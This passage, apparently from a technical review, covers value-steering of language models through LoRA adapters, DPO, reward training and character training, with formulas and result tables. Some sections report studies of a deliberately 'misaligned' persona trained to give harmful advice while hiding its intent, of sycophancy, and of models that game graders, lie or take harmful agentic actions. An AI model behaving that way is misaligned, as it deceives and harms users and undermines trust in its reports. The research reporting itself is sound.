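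The condition with adapters and no value prompt uses the same selection. The prompt doesn't state the user's values, but the system has already used her profile to choose which two adapters to attach. The experiment therefore measures how well adapters steer the model toward values that have already been chosen. It doesn't show how a model with one permanent self-direction adapter would treat every user.

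### Agreement with 152 value profiles

The user profiles came from 959 American adults who had completed the 57-item questionnaire. The researchers selected 152 of them to be as varied as possible, eight for each value that could rank highest. They tested the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 132 scenarios held back from training, one for each pair of values, which gave 20,064 answers per personalised method. The same models had written the test and training scenarios in the same style, and every pair of values had already appeared in training.

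GPT-4o-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, rated how strongly each answer expressed each value, from 1 to 6. The researchers then compared the order of those ratings with the order of the user's priorities, counting only values relevant to the scenario. Their main measure is Spearman's rank correlation. If there are no ties, it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $n$ is the number of values and $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of value $i$. Suppose a user ranks self-direction first, then achievement, caring and security. An answer that swaps achievement and caring scores 0.8, and one that reverses the whole order scores −1. An average near zero means that the answers follow the user's priorities no better than chance.

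The table gives the average correlation and the average logical quality score, which a GPT-4o judge assigned from 1 to 5. The Qwen3 8B run was a less thoroughly tuned replication.

| Method | Llama: agreement | Llama: logic | Qwen: agreement | Qwen: logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No personalisation | 0.131 | 4.00 | 0.096 | 4.07 |
| User's demographics in prompt | 0.133 | 3.95 | 0.083 | 4.01 |
| Full value profile in prompt | 0.292 | 3.64 | 0.399 | 2.90 |
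| Activation steering | 0.336 | 3.46 | 0.343 | 3.24 |
| Targeted prompt | 0.372 | 3.81 | 0.541 | 3.49 |
| Adapters | 0.377 | 3.70 | 0.249 | 3.98 |
| Steering and targeted prompt | 0.478 | 3.16 | 0.543 | 2.74 |
| Adapters and targeted prompt | 0.522 | 3.41 | 0.593 | 3.30 |

On Llama, the adapters beat the targeted prompt by only 0.005. The differences the researchers tested formally have margins of error of about 0.01, so this one is probably noise. Someone who can write the right two values into the prompt probably gains nothing on this measure by training 19 adapters instead.

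The adapters increase agreement beyond what the prompt achieves alone. The prompt alone raises agreement by 0.241 and the adapters alone by 0.246. Together they raise it by 0.391, about 80% of the 0.487 expected if their effects were fully additive. The prompt and the weight update apparently do partly different things. One possible reason is that the prompt specifies the user's priorities while the adapters weaken the model's habit of recommending the cautious or caring option, but nobody has tested this.

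LoRA does less well on Qwen. The adapters alone reach less than half the agreement that the prompt alone does, and adding them to the prompt raises agreement by only 0.052. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suggest that Qwen follows explicit instructions so well that little is left to gain. That would explain the small gain from combining them, but not why the adapters alone do worse than on Llama. Qwen's logic score with adapters is almost the same as without personalisation, so the adapters may have changed this model less.

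### Users who value power and achievement

Agreement was lowest for users who put self-enhancement first. With adapters and prompt together, it was 0.41 for users who most value power over others and 0.43 for those who most value achievement, compared with 0.61 for those who most value nature. The researchers conjecture that earlier training made the model prosocial and cautious, so values that conflict with these tendencies are harder to bring out.

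Without personalisation, agreement was −0.04 for users who value power over other people and 0.24 for users who value nature, which supports the idea of a prosocial default. The adapters and prompt raised agreement by 0.45 for the first group and 0.37 for the second. Users who put achievement first gained less, 0.32. The low final score for users who value power therefore comes mainly from their low starting point. A stronger adapter might close the gap, though perhaps with a further loss in logic.

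### Logical quality and the human checks

Logic scores fell as agreement improved. Llama's average score from the judge dropped by 0.30 points with the adapters and by 0.59 with the adapters and the prompt. The judge was told to ignore which side the advice took, but may not have done so. With prompting alone, answers targeting values such as achievement and self-direction scored 3.68, compared with 3.86 for those targeting socially focused values.

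To check the judge, 52 people rated 299 of the answers with the same rubric.

| Method | People | GPT-4o judge |
|---|---|---|
| No personalisation | 4.10 | 3.97 |
| Targeted prompt | 4.04 | 3.88 |
| Adapters and targeted prompt | 3.88 | 3.41 |

On the same sample, reasoning scores fell by 0.22 points when people rated the responses and by 0.56 when the judge did. The decline in reasoning is therefore probably real but smaller than the automatic scores imply. Agreement on individual ratings was low. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, it was 0.10 between two people and 0.21 between the judge and a person. Poole and Jahanbakhsh point out that the judge agreed with people about twice as well as people agreed with each other.

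A second study asked 51 people how strongly the answers expressed particular values. It compared the unpersonalised model with targeted prompting and left out the adapters so that style changes from fine-tuning would not influence the ratings. No human reader has therefore confirmed that the adapters' answers express the intended values more strongly. This matters because models from one company labelled the training answers, expanded them into full advice and rated the results. An adapter could have learned phrases that GPT-4o tends to use when writing about independence, and GPT-4o-mini could have recognised them.

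Even with prompting, people's average rating of the targeted values rose by only 0.19 points on the six-point scale, while their ratings of other values stayed the same. Prompting had nearly tripled the rank correlation, so a large gain on that measure can correspond to a difference that readers barely notice. The automatic and human ratings correlated at 0.48.

### Pairs of advice and pairs of statements

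DPO moved advice toward a user's values in Poole and Jahanbakhsh's study, but it had almost no effect on moral verdicts when Nie and colleagues used it on pairs of bare value statements. The difference in training text is the most likely reason. Poole and Jahanbakhsh trained on full answers to dilemmas and tested on full answers to similar dilemmas. A model trained on bare statements could learn to prefer the sentence "stability matters little to me" without learning how to judge a person who refuses a loan.

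*The Value Axis* (2026) gives an example of how well DPO can work when the test resembles the training. The researchers trained 50 adapters on Qwen3 8B, each to prefer one arbitrary item, such as a bolt cutter, from a list of four or five. They used the same rank and $\alpha$ as the value-profile study. On prompts with unfamiliar alternatives, the models picked the trained item 88% of the time, up from 27%. Such a preference is far simpler than a value, so the result shows only that small DPO adapters can learn a consistent preference.

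The two studies also use different measures. A rater of value expression considers the reasons given, so advice that dwells on freedom can score higher on self-direction even if the recommendation stays the same. The Reddit test measures only how much probability shifts between verdicts. The studies also trained in different directions, one strengthening values and the other weakening them.

These explanations are conjecture, because the studies differ in several respects at once. Testing the advice-trained adapters on the Reddit posts would distinguish between them. If the verdicts changed, the training text was the main problem in the survey study. If they did not, much of the success with advice may come from changes in what the model says about values rather than in what it recommends.

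### Adding two adapters

*Model vs. User* (2026) points out that fine-tuning toward a value profile has the drawback of fixing that profile. Separate adapters partly avoid this. Nineteen attention adapters of the size used here take up about half a gigabyte and provide 171 pairs of values without further training.

To combine two adapters, one adds their products:

$$\Delta W = \frac{\alpha}{r}\,\big(c_1 B_1A_1 + c_2 B_2A_2\big)$$

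The weights $c_1$ and $c_2$ set how strongly each one acts, and the result is an ordinary adapter of rank at most $2r$. Averaging the $A$ matrices and the $B$ matrices separately does something else, because

$$(B_1+B_2)(A_1+A_2) = B_1A_1 + B_2A_2 + B_1A_2 + B_2A_1$$

The last two terms connect one adapter's input directions to the other's output directions, and training did not optimize those connections. They are also arbitrary, because reversing the sign of both $A_1$ and $B_1$ leaves the first adapter unchanged but reverses both extra terms. *New LoRA Skills Should Read but Never Write* (2026) raises the same problem for methods that learn connections between adapters.

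Adapters can interfere with each other even when they are added correctly. *Preference-Aligned LoRA Merging* (2026) reports that directly merged adapters often perform poorly because their tasks are misaligned. *Position* (2025), a paper on the limits of reusing adapters, analyses adapters that each store new facts. When the facts share a component, such as the same relation, each adapter also responds to inputs meant for another, even in a weighted sum. Value adapters trained only on requests for advice probably share such a component. An adapter for caring could then push the answer about the job toward caring even if nobody depends on the user.

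Choosing adapters for each request reduces the problem. *LoRA on the Go* (2025) describes a method that weights adapters by their relevance to the input, so unrelated ones get weights near zero. The value-profile system chooses more coarsely, using two adapters and leaving out the other 17.

The right outcome is less clear when the two selected values conflict. In the simplified job question, the model recommends keeping the job with a probability of 73%, or log-odds of 1.0. If the self-direction adapter lowers the log-odds by 1.5, the security adapter raises them by 1.2, and the effects add, the log-odds become 0.7 and the probability 67%. A user who cares a great deal about both values would then get nearly the same recommendation as one who cares about neither. She might want a third plan, such as negotiating unpaid leave to test the studio, but adding two changes to the log-odds of keeping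 the job can't be expected to produce one. Poole and Jahanbakhsh acknowledge that values in tension may partly cancel and suggest weights that depend on the value or the context.

An alternative is to combine models' answers instead of their weights. *Contextual Moral Value Alignment Through Context-Based Aggregation* (2024) uses reinforcement learning to train five versions of a 12-billion-parameter assistant, each on a different moral reward. All five answer a question, and a sixth model with a rank-128 adapter writes the final answer from their replies and a profile of the user's moral values. The final answer can draw on competing arguments to reach a compromise, but six models have to generate text for every question.

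### How much of an adapter to apply

Multiplying an adapter by a constant changes its strength after training. If the self-direction adapter lowers the log-odds of keeping the job by 1.5 at full strength, and the effect is proportional to the multiplier, then the probability of keeping the job is 56% at half strength, 38% at full strength and 12% at double strength. A multiplier of −1 raises it to 92%.

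Real models follow this pattern only within limits. Kangaslahti and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Continuous Language Model Interpolation for Dynamic and Controllable Text Generation*, tested it on Llama 2 7B with five attributes of style and tone: simplicity, formality, politeness, sentiment and humour. They trained two adapters for each, one at either extreme, and mixed them with a weight $t$:

$$\Delta W(t) = t\,B_+A_+ + (1-t)\,B_-A_-$$

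At $t = 0$ only the adapter for the low extreme acts, and at $t = 1$ only the one for the high extreme. The models continued 1,000 story prompts, and classifiers scored the results. Scores for every attribute rose smoothly as $t$ increased from 0 to 1. Politeness, formality and simplicity rose roughly in a straight line, while sentiment and humour levelled off near the ends. The trend continued somewhat outside that range, but below about −1 and above about 2 the scores became erratic and the models became much worse at predicting ordinary text.

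They also mixed all five attributes, with weights that summed to 1. Changing one attribute mostly didn't affect the others, with exceptions such as humour and formality. This low entanglement is encouraging, but the weights themselves reduce it, because with equal weights each attribute acts at only a fifth of its strength. The same choice arises when combining value adapters, since averaging two adapters halves the contribution of each, while adding them at full strength takes the model further from its original weights.

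These attributes concern how a text sounds, and Kangaslahti and Alvarez-Melis did not test values. A similar curve for a value adapter would take little compute and would show whether halving the adapter's strength halves the change in advice, and how quickly logical quality falls. Poole and Jahanbakhsh ran a similar search for activation steering, weighting logic and value expression equally. Running the same search over adapter strength would make the comparison between the two methods more informative.

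### Adapters in reinforcement learning from human feedback

Unlike DPO, reinforcement learning needs no written answers to train on. In 2023 its main obstacle was memory, because the usual algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), keeps four large networks in memory at once: the model being trained, a frozen copy of it, the reward model, and a network that predicts future rewards.

Sun, Gupta and Iyyer (2023), in *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization*, used LoRA to train LLaMA 7B on two high-end graphics processors instead of eight. They put rank-8 adapters on the attention matrices and set $\alpha$ to 64. Simulated human judges preferred the adapted model's answers to those of an older OpenAI model 47.5% of the time, compared with 46.7% for a published, fully fine-tuned model. The comparison is approximate because the published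 model had trained for fewer steps. Lowering $\alpha$ to 1 reduced the adapted model's score by about 6 percentage points.

More surprisingly, Sun and colleagues found that removing the penalty for drifting away from the frozen copy did no harm, and the adapted model then scored 48.2%. They proposed that LoRA itself restrains the model, because most of the original weights stay fixed. They lacked the resources to repeat the test with full fine-tuning, so the restraint may have nothing to do with LoRA. They also found that PPO made answers less factual and that LoRA largely prevented this. The reward was general helpfulness, so the study shows that adapters can learn from a reward model, but not that they can learn a chosen value from one.

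### Rewarding moral choices

Newer work rewards models for following particular moral principles. In *MoralReason*, An and Du (2025) used 680 dilemmas, each with two possible actions, on which human annotators had disagreed. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned through each dilemma as a utilitarian, who aims for the best outcome, as a deontologist, who asks what duty requires, and as a virtue ethicist, who asks what a good person would do. An and Du then trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to match one framework, rewarding both its choice and its style of reasoning. The experiment is evidence about training with rewards, not about LoRA specifically.

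The training algorithm was Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and each answer's reward $R_i$ is compared with the others:

$$\text{advantage}_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{standard deviation}(R)}$$

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. Suppose the model answers the job question eight times, and two answers recommend resigning and earn a reward of 1. Those two get an advantage of 1.73 and the other six get −0.58. If all eight recommend keeping the job, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. Training on rewards can therefore strengthen a leaning the model sometimes shows, but is slow to create one it almost never shows. An and Du added the reward for reasoning partly because rewards for the choice alone were too sparse. DPO avoids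 this problem because its training data includes the preferred answer.

On unseen dilemmas, the model's alignment score rose by 0.757 for utilitarianism and 0.450 for deontology. These figures do not mean that 76% or 45% more of its choices matched the framework. The score takes the share of matching choices for each framework, $s_f$, and converts the three shares into a distribution:

$$\tilde{s}_f = \frac{e^{s_f/\tau}}{\sum_{f'} e^{s_{f'}/\tau}}$$

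With $\tau = 1$, the highest possible score would be $e/(e+2)$, about 0.58, so the score could rise by 0.757 only with a smaller $\tau$, which magnifies small differences between frameworks. Another weakness of the deontological result is that the first of the two actions is the deontological choice in 74.7% of the evaluation dilemmas, so a model that had learned always to choose the first action would look fairly deontological.

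According to An and Du, Tennant and colleagues (2024) had earlier rewarded a model for utilitarian or deontological moves in games such as the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where two players do best together by cooperating but each is tempted to cheat. The trained model also followed its principle in similar games. An and Du object that those games resemble the training games too closely to prove much, though their own test dilemmas come from the same collection as their training dilemmas.

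Rewarding a value can also encourage unintended behaviour. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) considers which values would make a model more sycophantic if the judge that scores its answers gave them too much weight. Claude Sonnet 4 assessed 3,602 labels for values and groups of values, using criteria such as whether rewarding the value would favour agreement over correctness. It classified 2,072 of them (58%) as likely to increase sycophancy. This first step relies on a model's reading of the labels and does not measure the effect of training. In the running case, a judge that rewards respect for a user's independence could give high marks to any answer that endorses the plan she already prefers, including the plan to keep her job.

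## Training an adapter on a written character

Character training starts from a written description of the assistant, rather than from ratings, paired answers or rewards. Language models turn that description into training examples. Anthropic and OpenAI use forms of character training on their own assistants but have not disclosed the full procedure. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues built the first open version, described in *Open Character Training* (2025). They trained adapters for 11 personas on three instruction-tuned models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B.

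### From a constitution to an adapter

The description, called a constitution, is a list of about ten first-person statements. Maiya and colleagues wrote the constitutions by hand and revised them after testing early models. Eight of the personas are mostly about manner (sarcastic, poetic, remorseful and so on), and the other three are more directly about values.

| Persona | Statements | What the constitution describes |
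|---|---|---|
| Flourishing | 15 | Tells hard truths, avoids harm to humanity, puts humanity's good before its own interests |
| Loving | 10 | Shows care for all beings, validates feelings, offers hope |
| Misaligned | 10 | Gives plausible advice that causes harm, discourages empathy, hides its intent |

In the first stage, a larger model demonstrates the character. For each statement in the constitution, the researchers wrote five user messages that call for it, and Llama 3.3 70B wrote 45 more, making about 500 messages per constitution. They added LIMA, an existing set of general prompts. The teacher, GLM 4.5 Air from the Chinese company Z.ai, answered all of them with the constitution in its instructions. The student model answered the same messages without it. DPO then trained the student with the teacher's answers as chosen and its own as rejected. The training data omit the constitution,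 so the adapter has to produce the character without it. Maiya and colleagues also added a small supervised term that raises the probability of the chosen answer, which can fall even when DPO succeeds.

In the second stage, the student wrote its own training data. It responded 1,000 times to each of ten prompts to describe itself, for instance in a Wikipedia-style biography or a letter to an earlier version of itself. It also held 2,000 ten-turn conversations in which it played both sides. The researchers then trained a second adapter with SFT on these 12,000 transcripts, hoping the model would fill in details of the character that the constitution leaves out. The nonchalant Llama, for example, gave itself eight guiding principles, beginning with an easy-going nature.

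Finally, they merged the two adapters linearly. Interference is less of a concern here than with separately trained adapters, because the second adapter was trained on top of the first.

The published examples include changes in content as well as tone. When a user asked how to convince a doctor that an MRI scan was unnecessary, the original Llama replied that it couldn't advise on deceiving the doctor. The flourishing version advised the user not to avoid the test and asked whether cost or discomfort was the reason for the question. When another user asked how to assert control in a relationship, the misaligned version recommended passive-aggressive comments and withholding affection.

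### A silent choice between two traits

Models' descriptions of their own personalities match people's impressions of them poorly, so Maiya and colleagues tested which traits models choose to adopt. They gave a model two of 144 single-word traits, such as "cautious" and "adventurous", and told it to adopt whichever it would most like, without stating its choice. The model then answered a message from a public collection of chatbot conversations. Another model, GLM 4.5 Air, judged from the answer which trait the first had adopted.

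From 25,000 such judgments, the researchers calculated Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. If two traits have ratings $R_i$ and $R_j$, the expected probability that the model picks the first is

$$P(i \text{ over } j) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_j - R_i)/400}}$$

A trait rated 200 points above another should win about 76% of the time. Each trait took part in about 350 comparisons.

In Llama, the flourishing and loving constitutions lowered the ratings of traits such as arrogance. The flourishing version leaned further towards ethics and away from sycophancy, while the loving version became more gentle and contemplative. The misaligned version became more argumentative and less remorseful. Before training, the three models ranked the traits quite differently, with an average rank correlation of 0.44. Training on the loving constitution raised the correlation to 0.87. This is roughly what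 one would expect when three student models are trained to imitate one teacher model, but it means the adapters outweighed most of the models' earlier differences.

Maiya and colleagues argue that the models learned the spirit of each constitution, because opposed traits fell even though the constitutions describe only desired behaviour. This slightly overstates the case. The loving constitution mentions avoiding harshness and judgment, and the misaligned one mentions discouraging empathy. Elo ratings are also normally zero-sum, so some traits have to fall when others rise, but the traits that fall don't have to be the opposites of those that rise.

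The judge sees only the answer, so the result may not reflect a preference. A model that can no longer sound blunt will appear to choose "gentle" whenever the two traits are paired. To test whether the model could have chosen otherwise, researchers could instruct it to adopt each trait by name and check that the judge recognises the trait in its answers.

### Instructions to drop the role

If training changes the assistant's default behaviour, a request to stop acting should have little effect. Maiya and colleagues appended one of eight instructions, such as "DO NOT ROLE-PLAY. Respond naturally only.", to each of 500 prompts. A small classifier then predicted which of the 11 personas had produced each answer. The researchers scored its predictions with F1, where perfect identification gives 1 and random guessing gives about 0.09.

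The fine-tuned models kept their personas best on average. When the constitution was given only as a system prompt, the answers often returned to the style of a generic assistant. Activation steering maintained the personas well on Llama and Gemma but not on Qwen.

The instructions are a weak test of the model's values. Five of the eight ask for a different style, and the other three ask the model to respond naturally or in a way that feels like itself. A model that is now loving by default can reasonably comply with those three by giving a loving answer. It is also odd to count it in a model's favour that it stays poetic when asked for a neutral tone, since it has failed to do what the user asked.

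In a second test, the original model answered the user's first message, the user said "Tell me more", and the adapted model continued. The original model's answer makes the adapted model more likely to revert to ordinary assistant behaviour. The first two rows below give the classifier's F1 on the continuation. The other rows show how often a GLM judge found the fully trained model's answers more coherent than those of an alternative.

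| Measure | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1, first stage only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| F1, both stages | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| Wins against a system prompt | 89.2% | 93.4% | 56.5% |
| Wins against activation steering | 78.4% | 94.4% | 82.1% |
| Wins against the first stage only | 77.0% | 75.4% | 87.9% |

The second stage clearly helps, but the reason is uncertain. It adds about 8 million training tokens to the first stage's 6 million, and some of the added tokens come from ten-turn conversations, whereas the first stage used single answers. Longer training, or practice at staying in character over several turns, could explain the gain even if self-description has no special effect. *A list of research directions in character training*, a post on the forum LessWrong, names the relative importance of the self-descriptions and the conversations as an open question.

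### General ability

Maiya and colleagues ran five standard benchmarks on the three value-related personas. TruthfulQA consists of questions that invite common misconceptions, and ARC Challenge consists of school science questions. Each group of scores gives the percentages for Llama, Qwen and Gemma, in that order.

| Persona | TruthfulQA | ARC Challenge | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.9 / 54.7 / 43.9 | 59.2 / 59.0 / 59.0 | 67.4 / 74.1 / 60.6 |
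| Flourishing | 42.9 / 47.9 / 44.5 | 56.0 / 61.3 / 57.3 | 64.1 / 74.2 / 59.5 |
| Loving | 45.4 / 47.4 / 46.6 | 58.4 / 60.5 / 57.2 | 65.3 / 74.4 / 59.2 |
| Misaligned | 34.1 / 35.6 / 35.8 | 41.9 / 52.7 / 49.3 | 53.9 / 73.5 / 56.8 |

The large drops occur with the misaligned persona and may be intended behaviour. Its constitution calls for misleading information, so many of the teacher's answers to factual questions were subtly wrong. Training may have made the misaligned Llama more likely to give wrong answers without removing any of its knowledge.

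The claim that the other personas have almost no effect is roughly right, except for two of Qwen's scores. Under both benign personas, its TruthfulQA score fell by about 7 points, and its score on WinoGrande, a test of pronoun reference, rose from 59.5% to about 70%. Neither constitution explains a gain that large, so it may reflect a change in how the model handles the test format.

Maiya and colleagues suggest that LoRA itself may have protected the models' abilities. They did not train any model with full fine-tuning for comparison, so both this suggestion and the idea that a low-rank update is enough for a character remain untested.

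### A deeper change or a persistent style

Tone alone could produce the pressure-test scores that Maiya and colleagues take as a sign of "a deeper change in the assistant's persona". Suppose the woman with the studio idea asks the loving model for advice. It could warmly tell her to keep her secure job or to resign, and the classifier would probably label either answer loving. Only the recommendation would show how much weight the model gives to security, and no test in the study scores recommendations. In the paper's opening example, five personas respond to a user who wants to buy steroids, and all five refuse, each in its own voice.

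Another weakness is that GLM 4.5 Air wrote the chosen answers and later judged both the trait choices and the coherence of the results. Because the rejected answers came from the student, DPO rewarded anything that distinguishes GLM's writing from the student's. In the published examples, the original Llama often answers in numbered lists and the fully trained versions do not, though no constitution mentions lists. A GLM judge might well find GLM-like prose more coherent. GLM's style can't explain the F1 scores, though, since all 11 personas had the same teacher. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge possible "bias and circularity" and recommend human raters and other judges.

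*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that a convincing persona changes what a model believes. Models given personas through supervised fine-tuning adopted the new identity 98% of the time, but Llama 3.3 70B defended falsehoods that fit the persona's era in only 14% of cases. Models that had become broadly harmful after training on narrow harmful data defended falsehoods in 56% of cases. The study's fine-tuning was simpler than the two-stage pipeline, so self-description might still make a difference.

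Even the style weakens when the format changes. *Character trained models can struggle to generalise*, another LessWrong post, tested ten of the released personas. In ordinary chat, the classifier identified them about as well as in the original study, with F1 between 0.86 and 0.94. When the same adapters worked through a task with simulated tools that ended in sending an email, F1 on the text of the emails fell to between 0.29 and 0.55, still above the 0.18 to 0.26 of the first-stage adapters.

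The drop could have benign causes. The classifier was trained on chat, and an email written for someone else arguably should not sound like the assistant. A commenter suggested that the models might show less of their character in emails even without the tools. The experiment also left out the misaligned persona, whose adapter has restricted access, so it did not test the most informative case, a businesslike email that subtly misleads its recipient.

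The only other replication is informal. *Teaching AI to Embody Characters*, one person's account of 47 training runs on five personas, reports substantial improvements. However, the training began with self-description and ended with DPO, so it tested a variant of the method.

### Different judges and moral dilemmas

*Side Effects of Character Training*, an anonymous preprint, comes closer to measuring values. It tests the 11 released Qwen adapters on moral dilemmas, with judges that include Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each judge compares two models' answers to a dilemma and picks the one that better fits a given constitution. The judge isn't told which models wrote the answers. The method combines these choices into a trust score for each model, giving more weight to judges whose own answers fit the constitution.

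On average, adapters scored 156 Elo points above the original Qwen on their own constitutions. A gain of $g$ points multiplies the trust score by $10^{g/400}$, so 156 points correspond to a factor of about 2.5. The sycophantic adapter gained 241 points and the misaligned one 115. The flourishing adapter (the preprint calls it "goodness") gained only 15, a factor of 1.09, probably because Qwen's developers had already trained the original model to be helpful, honest and harmless. Nie and colleagues found a similar limit when they tried to raise survey ratings that were already high.

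All the other adapters lowered the flourishing score, even the loving one. The cause may be fine-tuning itself rather than their constitutions. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026), fine-tuning on unrelated traits tended to push a Qwen model's character back towards its base model, with a correlation of 0.88 across 24 traits. If Qwen 2.5 behaves the same way, almost any further training would undo some of its earlier moral training.

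The sarcastic adapter scored 140 on the misaligned constitution, higher than the misaligned adapter. A system prompt asking for sarcasm had no such effect, apparently because the judges read the result as a performance. The comparison is shaky because the weighting assumes that a model which fits a constitution is a good judge of it. According to the preprint, this assumption may fail for a constitution devoted to sabotage.

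The preprint also combined each of three adapters (loving, sarcastic and misaligned) with each of three system prompts for the same characters. The choice of adapter explained 95% of the variation in scores on the loving constitution but 43% on the misaligned one, where a loving prompt undid most of the misaligned adapter's effect. This is a better test of values under pressure than a request for a neutral tone, because the prompt can describe a conflicting character. But it covers nine combinations on one model, and Qwen's earlier training may have favoured the loving character.

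### A constitution about risk

Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, avoid both the outside teacher and the judge of tone. Their constitutions describe an assistant that dislikes risking its own resources, and most of their test questions have a correct answer. The target is the utility function

$$u(x) = -e^{-\lambda x}, \qquad \lambda = 0.01 \text{ per dollar}$$

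For a coin flip between 100 dollars and nothing, the average of $e^{-\lambda X}$ is 0.684, so the flip is worth the same as a sure $-100\ln 0.684 \approx 38$ dollars. The assistant should therefore choose the flip over a sure 37 dollars but not over a sure 39.

The student writes an answer to a prompt $x$, and a frozen copy of the same model scores that answer with the constitution $c$ in its instructions. Training the adapter minimises

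$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_0(y\mid c, x)\big]$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the student and $\pi_0$ the frozen copy. The loss is lowest when the student answers as the copy would with the constitution in front of it. Dhoot and colleagues used 960 open-ended situations and four Qwen and Gemma models with 9 to 31 billion parameters. They kept menus of numerical gambles out of training, so the main test format was new to the adapters.

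For comparison, they trained other copies of the models directly on such menus. They then changed the test so that the model had to decide within a longer piece of work, act through a tool call, interpret words such as "likely" instead of numbers, or divide a budget freely. The best character-trained Qwen models chose correctly in 90% and 95% of these cases, compared with 46% to 57% for the menu-trained ones. On Gemma, the menu-trained models did as well as the character-trained ones or better.

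These results are the best evidence so far that training on a written character can change a model's choices as well as its tone. However, the Qwen figures come from the best of 12 constitutions, and all four altered tests reward caution. The largest Gemma model learned to avoid risk but not how much risk to avoid. On gambles near the target's threshold, where caution can be a mistake, it was too cautious every time.

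Caution about the assistant's own resources also carried over only weakly to a user's money, even on the Gemma models, where the training worked best. An adapter trained this way might therefore have little effect on the financial advice an assistant gives users.

Wording mattered, as it did for survey statements. Descriptions of what the assistant is ("I am risk-averse") worked better on all four models than procedures for particular situations. Adding worked examples usually made the results worse. As a side effect, the training made all four models more inclined to prefer immediate rewards.

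### Learning the preferences without behaving better

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on constitutions with five rules. Three concern harm, honesty and gaming evaluations. The other two are new preferences for the model, one for six particular cheeses and one for America. They used invented documents about the rules, supervised fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning with a judge that checked answers against the constitution.

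After training, the models nearly always picked the listed cheese and the American company. The researchers had written different reasons for the rules into different versions of the constitution, and when asked to explain a choice, models cited the reason from their own version.

Behaviour under the other rules improved less. The models exploited flawed grading rules less often in short writing tasks, but about as often as the original model in one of the coding tests. Lying on factual questions fell during the first two stages, then rose almost to its original rate after the third. In simulated agent tasks that tempt a model to do harm, two of the three versions took harmful actions somewhat more often than the original model. The other version, which justified the rules by appeal to American interests, took them about as often as the original.

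## What the adapter changes inside the network

An adapter that makes a model recommend leaving a secure job may have added a new way of weighing jobs, or it may use one the model learned in pretraining from advice written by people who prize independence. The model's recommendations look the same in either case, so researchers have compared its activations and weights before and after training.

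### Adding the same vector to every input

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, argue for the second possibility. They tested it with an adapter too simple to do much computing of its own. Their shift adapter has one trained vector $b_\ell$ for each layer $\ell$ and adds it to the residual stream after that layer:

$$h_\ell(x) \leftarrow h_\ell(x) + b_\ell$$

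The vector is the same at every position of every input $x$. For Llama 3.1 8B, there are 32 vectors of 4,096 numbers each, a total of 131,072. A rank-8 LoRA adapter on all seven matrices has about 21 million numbers. The operation is the same as in activation steering, but gradient descent finds the vector from example answers.

A LoRA adapter can add a different vector for each input, while a shift adapter always adds the same one. If a model trained with a shift adapter treats two questions differently, the frozen layers must be computing the difference. They can do this because the same shift can affect a unit differently depending on its gate input. In the earlier feed-forward example, adding 3 to a gate input of −2 made a unit active. On a recipe question with a gate input of −6, adding 3 would leave the unit nearly inactive.

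Gröger and colleagues trained both kinds of adapter on 17 tasks with labelled answers, such as science questions and text classification. They used 18 models and searched for the best learning rate separately for each adapter, model and task. The table gives average accuracy.

| Models | No training | Shift adapter | Rank-8 LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 18 | 0.620 | 0.746 | 0.745 | 0.718 |
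| 3 never instruction-tuned | 0.592 | 0.748 | 0.743 | 0.707 |

The second row matters because most value experiments start from instruction-tuned models, where a constant push might work only because earlier training had prepared the model for it. On these tasks, the push works just as well without that preparation. (Full fine-tuning ran for only 500 steps, so its lower score is weak evidence against it.)

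### How much of a LoRA adapter is constant

Equal scores don't show that LoRA works in the same way. Gröger and colleagues therefore split what a trained LoRA adapter adds at each matrix into two parts. If $z$ is the input to the matrix, $\mu$ the average input and $\Delta W$ the adapter's update, then

$$\Delta W z = \Delta W\mu + \Delta W(z-\mu)$$

The first part is the same for every input and the second varies.

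The invented rank-1 adapter from the earlier example had detector values of 0.50, 0.30, 0.02 and −0.20 on four prompts, an average of 0.155. Its constant part alone would lower the log-odds of the cautious answer by about 0.47 on all four prompts, including the one about lending out emergency savings, where the full adapter raised the log-odds. The constant part accounts for only a quarter of the average squared size of what this adapter adds, compared with 89% in the trained adapters.

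Real adapters therefore seem to push different inputs much more uniformly than the invented one does. But every training example in these experiments called for the trained behaviour, so training did little to make the adapters treat inputs differently. The effect of a value adapter trained with contrasting examples might vary more between inputs.

The researchers then ran the adapters with one part missing. On the 17 tasks, the constant part alone kept 85% of the improvement, and the varying part alone kept 61%. When they removed the constant part in two other ways, 75% and 84% of the improvement remained, so either part alone can produce most of the improvement on the tasks. The constant part mattered more for nine behaviours that the researchers also trained.

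| Behaviours | Constant part alone | Varying part alone |
|---|---|---|
| Traits: French, pirate, grumpy critic, bullet points | 88% | 33% |
| Transformations: copy the input, return its last word, echo it if a condition holds | 92% | 57% |
| Maps: letter cipher, lookup table | 74% | 26% |

None of the nine is a value. The pirate and the grumpy critic come closest, but they are manners of speaking, like the sarcastic persona in Maiya and colleagues' study. The score for these two measures how many words an answer shares with one from a model prompted to play the part. The conditional echo is relevant because a value also has to apply in some circumstances and not in others. The constant push can produce this echo because the frozen model can already check the condition.

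### Similar directions, different traits

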